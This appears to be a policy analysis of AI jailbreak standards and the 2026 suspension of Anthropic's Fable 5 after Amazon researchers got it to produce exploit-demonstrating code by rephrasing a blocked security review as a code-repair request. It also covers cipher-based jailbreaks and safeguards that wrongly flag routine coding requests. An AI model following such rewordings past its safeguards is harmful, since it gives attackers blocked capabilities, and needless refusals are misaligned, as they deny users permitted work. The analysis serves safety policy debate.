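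The standard's list of techniques includes text encodings by name, so a model that reliably answers weapons questions in a common cipher would fail. Testers combine an encoding with another technique rather than testing it alone, and they count a failure only if the whole combination works. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, so a model could meet the standard and still be vulnerable to someone who invents a code and revises it after each refusal.

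The standard requires only defences that other developers already use, so a company would find it hard to argue that it can't meet the standard. Timm and colleagues recommend filtering prompts and answers separately, and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations. They also advise companies to test jailbreaks in combination.

Anthropic's policy has a weaker version of the same idea. Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's significantly better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a release. FAR.AI's standard is also voluntary, though *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services.

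Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up in FAR.AI's tests, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results shouldn't be read as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. That's true, but the standard isn't meant to be comprehensive. A model that fails against cheap, mostly public techniques has a problem even if it does well on other tests.

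Passing a jailbreak test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe than failing one is that it is vulnerable. The listed techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI's random search put an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the share of combinations that work, which would still allow some 300,000 working combinations. Most would probably be minor variations on each other, but an attacker needs only one.

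Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. They mostly ran models at or near their highest reasoning levels, though they first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level. A customer who chooses a low reasoning level to save money may get a model that is easier to jailbreak than the one FAR.AI tested.

### Should there be a numerical pass mark?

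FAR.AI complains that companies usually describe a model's safeguards by comparing them with those of the previous model, which shows improvement but not whether the result is good enough. Without a pass mark, a company can interpret the result to suit its launch date. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, and nobody outside the company knows whether a score of 80% would have delayed its release. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, argues that the leaderboard results show the need for standards imposed from outside.

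Anthropic replies that it can't yet specify in detail which safeguards future models will need, and that it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Davies also observes that jailbreak attackers and defenders develop together, so attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

Encodings show why it is difficult to set a fixed test threshold in advance. Suppose a framework written in 2025 had required models to resist 99% of harmful requests in a fixed set of ciphers. Many models would have passed partly because they couldn't read the harder ciphers. A 2026 model that could read them might fail the same test despite having better safeguards, or pass it and still be vulnerable to a code that nobody had thought of in 2025. Companies could also train their models on the set until the score was a poor measure of resistance to other encodings.

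An existing benchmark shows another problem with relying on a single number. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, introduces the "Resilience Gap", which measures how much a model's safety score falls under jailbreak attempts. If one model responds safely to 98% of plain requests and 88% of jailbreaks, and another to 60% and 58%, the second has the smaller gap but is far less safe. A pass mark would need to cover performance under attack as well as the gap.

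These are good arguments against a permanent list of attacks with a score attached, but they are much less persuasive against a pass mark based on effort, which doesn't require anyone to predict the attacks. A company could require, for instance, that independent experts spend 300 hours without finding a reusable jailbreak for long cyber tasks, using any method they like, including new encodings. The test would get harder as attackers' tools improve, without anyone rewriting the rule. Anthropic's "several days" is already close to this, but it doesn't specify how many experts are involved, what access they get or what counts as a break.

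A release threshold based on the effort needed to find a jailbreak has to allow for the number of people who will attack the model after release, because a model that withstands several days of testing can still be jailbroken in its first week. Suppose an expert team takes ten days on average to find a jailbreak and has the same chance of success each day. One team testing for three days would have a 74% chance of finding nothing (e^−0.3). If ten equally good teams attacked the released model independently, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded within three days (1 − e^−3).

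The choice of testers also matters, because a company could meet its pass mark by hiring weak ones. AISI warned against comparing models by the time its jailbreaks took, and the same caution applies to comparing pass marks between companies. Even without a universal standard, a company could publish, before testing each model, the result that would delay its launch, including a separate limit for encoded requests. If Anthropic had done this for Fable 5, readers would have known whether it had already decided to accept a jailbreak that, like AISI's, worked mainly on single questions.

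## What happened when a reported jailbreak took a model off the market?

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1. Published accounts describe reworded requests in plain English, not a cipher, so the case isn't evidence about encoding-based jailbreaks. It is relevant because a fairly weak jailbreak was enough to prompt the withdrawal, and a report of a cipher jailbreak could now do the same.

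### From release to shutdown

On June 2, a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. As CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains, the order asks companies to let the government review their most capable models for cybersecurity risks up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

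Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards normally block. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon also called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason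 to damage the company. Amazon's spokesperson told Axios only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unexplained "national security threat". The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Trump approved the restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

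The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The jailbreak alone doesn't explain the controls on Mythos 5. Vetted partners already used Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted, so they would have gained nothing from bypassing Fable 5's. The controls make more sense if officials were worried about the underlying model, whoever was using it.

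### What Amazon found

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report. Anthropic isn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

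Anthropic gives a slightly different account, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because a script that tests a security patch often has to trigger the flaw to see whether the patch stops it. Running that script on an unpatched system would demonstrate the attack.

Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work and not a bypass, because defenders constantly need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She is right that the work is ordinary, but Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block requests to look for flaws, and the researchers got around them by rewording the request, which meets NIST's definition of a jailbreak. An attacker could use the same rewording, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. How much this matters depends on how good the model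 is at finding flaws that other tools miss.

### Did the jailbreak unlock anything new?

Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to less capable models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5. On Anthropic's later severity scale, this result would count as no capability gain.

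This is good evidence that the examples in the report were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaws the company had seen minor and relatively simple. Success on an easy task that Haiku can do doesn't show how well the same rewording would work on a hard one. The gap between models on hard tasks is large. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote working Firefox exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8 did.

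A better test would apply the rewording to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can exploit, then count how often Fable 5 produces a working attack. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its account of the episode doesn't include such a test.

The government feared that a jailbreak could give Fable 5's users the abilities of Mythos 5. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Given that concern, Opus 4.8's ability to find the same simple flaws wasn't very reassuring. The worry was reasonable on Thursday night, before anyone had compared the models. It's harder to judge whether it justified the directive, because the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Officials may have had evidence besides Amazon's report, but they haven't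 published any.

AISI's earlier jailbreak looks more serious than Amazon's, but it didn't lead to a withdrawal when Anthropic disclosed it at launch. So severity doesn't seem to have decided the government's response. A chief executive's phone call probably got more attention than a passage in a long system card.

Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration may also have contributed. The Pentagon had already named the company a supply-chain risk after disputes over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kahn relays an Axios report that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made things worse, because the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". That report relies on one unnamed source, so it isn't strong evidence of the administration's motive.

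### The demand for a fix

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls if it had "moved to fix or pause access". This seems unfair as a criticism of Anthropic's preparation, since the company had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. The criticism is stronger when applied to its response to Amazon's report, because Anthropic could have paused access for a few days while CAISI checked the finding.

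Anthropic answered that every company's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Moussouris went further and wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter in support of lifting the controls, organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. They argued that other models could do similar work and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed. The letter therefore adds little evidence about the jailbreak's severity, though it shows how much defenders valued access to the models.

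The experts are right that no company can promise a model without jailbreaks, which rules out withdrawing a model whenever someone finds one. But a cipher that reliably got Fable 5 to write new exploits for well-defended software would be a good reason to suspend access, even though every other model also has some weakness. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify withdrawing a model, and who decides.

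### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence, with help from Amazon. Poireault reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

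Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If that summary is accurate, the original withdrawal is harder to justify on technical grounds.

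The drawback is that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive at its first launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic didn't say how many more requests the classifier flags, but even a low rate would be noticeable. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary repair requests (an invented figure), a programmer who made 50 such requests a day would have about a 40% chance of at least one interruption each day (1 − 0.99^50).

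Blocked requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws, so the fix may not have limited an attacker much on the examples in Amazon's report. It makes more sense as protection against someone using the same rewording on harder code, where Opus 4.8 is much weaker.

Moussouris was therefore partly right. Anthropic could block the reported technique, but only by making the model less useful for the defensive work she described. Blocking a cipher would probably have disrupted less legitimate work, because programmers often ask for code repairs but rarely need to ask in cipher. Anthropic would also have found it harder to present an encoded request as normal use. But it would have had to show that the fix covered variations on the cipher, which could have kept the model offline longer.

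### What Anthropic promised the government

In return for lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's testers.
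- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a substantial amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools that the government can use across the industry.

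Early access to the safeguards is especially useful for finding encoding-based jailbreaks, because a tester who has only the bare model can't tell which ciphers the classifiers miss. But early access might not have prevented the June withdrawal, because according to Anthropic, the US government had already helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

The promise to share jailbreak findings addresses the problem more directly, since officials learned of this one from Amazon. But the promise might not have covered this finding, because Anthropic considered it minor. A rule requiring Anthropic to report any jailbreak that an outside company considers serious, along with Anthropic's own assessment, would have given officials both views at once.

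### The next launch: GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company to face restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Officials cited general security concerns, and the report doesn't mention a jailbreak.

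On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers first needed clearance from the government. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which is different from needing approval for each customer. But with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI had little reason to find out what would happen if it refused. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default".

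CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the public release followed on July 9. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had given the release a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

### Licensing without published rules

The official's reply correctly describes the executive order, but in practice a company that releases a model over officials' objections now risks having the government restrict it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls an implicit threat to all future frontier models. Adam Conner, who wrote it for the left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to the president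 having this power without public rules or a clear role for the courts.

Some commentators on the right agree about the effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order really created an involuntary approval system from the start. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 as settling whether the government was singling out Anthropic.

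Two cases in one month are weak evidence for a general theory, and both companies have since released more capable models to the public, so the system evidently doesn't stop every launch. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it delays or changes launches, because the government reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary reviews in early August and didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about the framework.

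In October, Conner returned to the subject in the legal publication Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists things that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. An ordinary licensing system would have criteria that applicants could read. Without such criteria, outsiders can't know whether a cipher would delay a launch if it worked only on single questions, or only if it worked on complete attacks.

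The secrecy could also make companies less willing to look for jailbreaks. If any reported jailbreak might lead to a model's withdrawal, a company has a reason to invite fewer outside testers or bind them to stricter confidentiality, and a competitor has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. A published threshold would reduce both incentives, because a company could show that a minor finding fell below it.

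Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect the UK's AISI, which found the most serious publicly reported jailbreak of Fable 5 before its launch. AISI is not among the testers listed for Fable 5.1, though that could have other causes, such as a lack of time. If the framework does prevent sharing, American companies will lose some of their best testers at a time when missing a jailbreak has more serious consequences.
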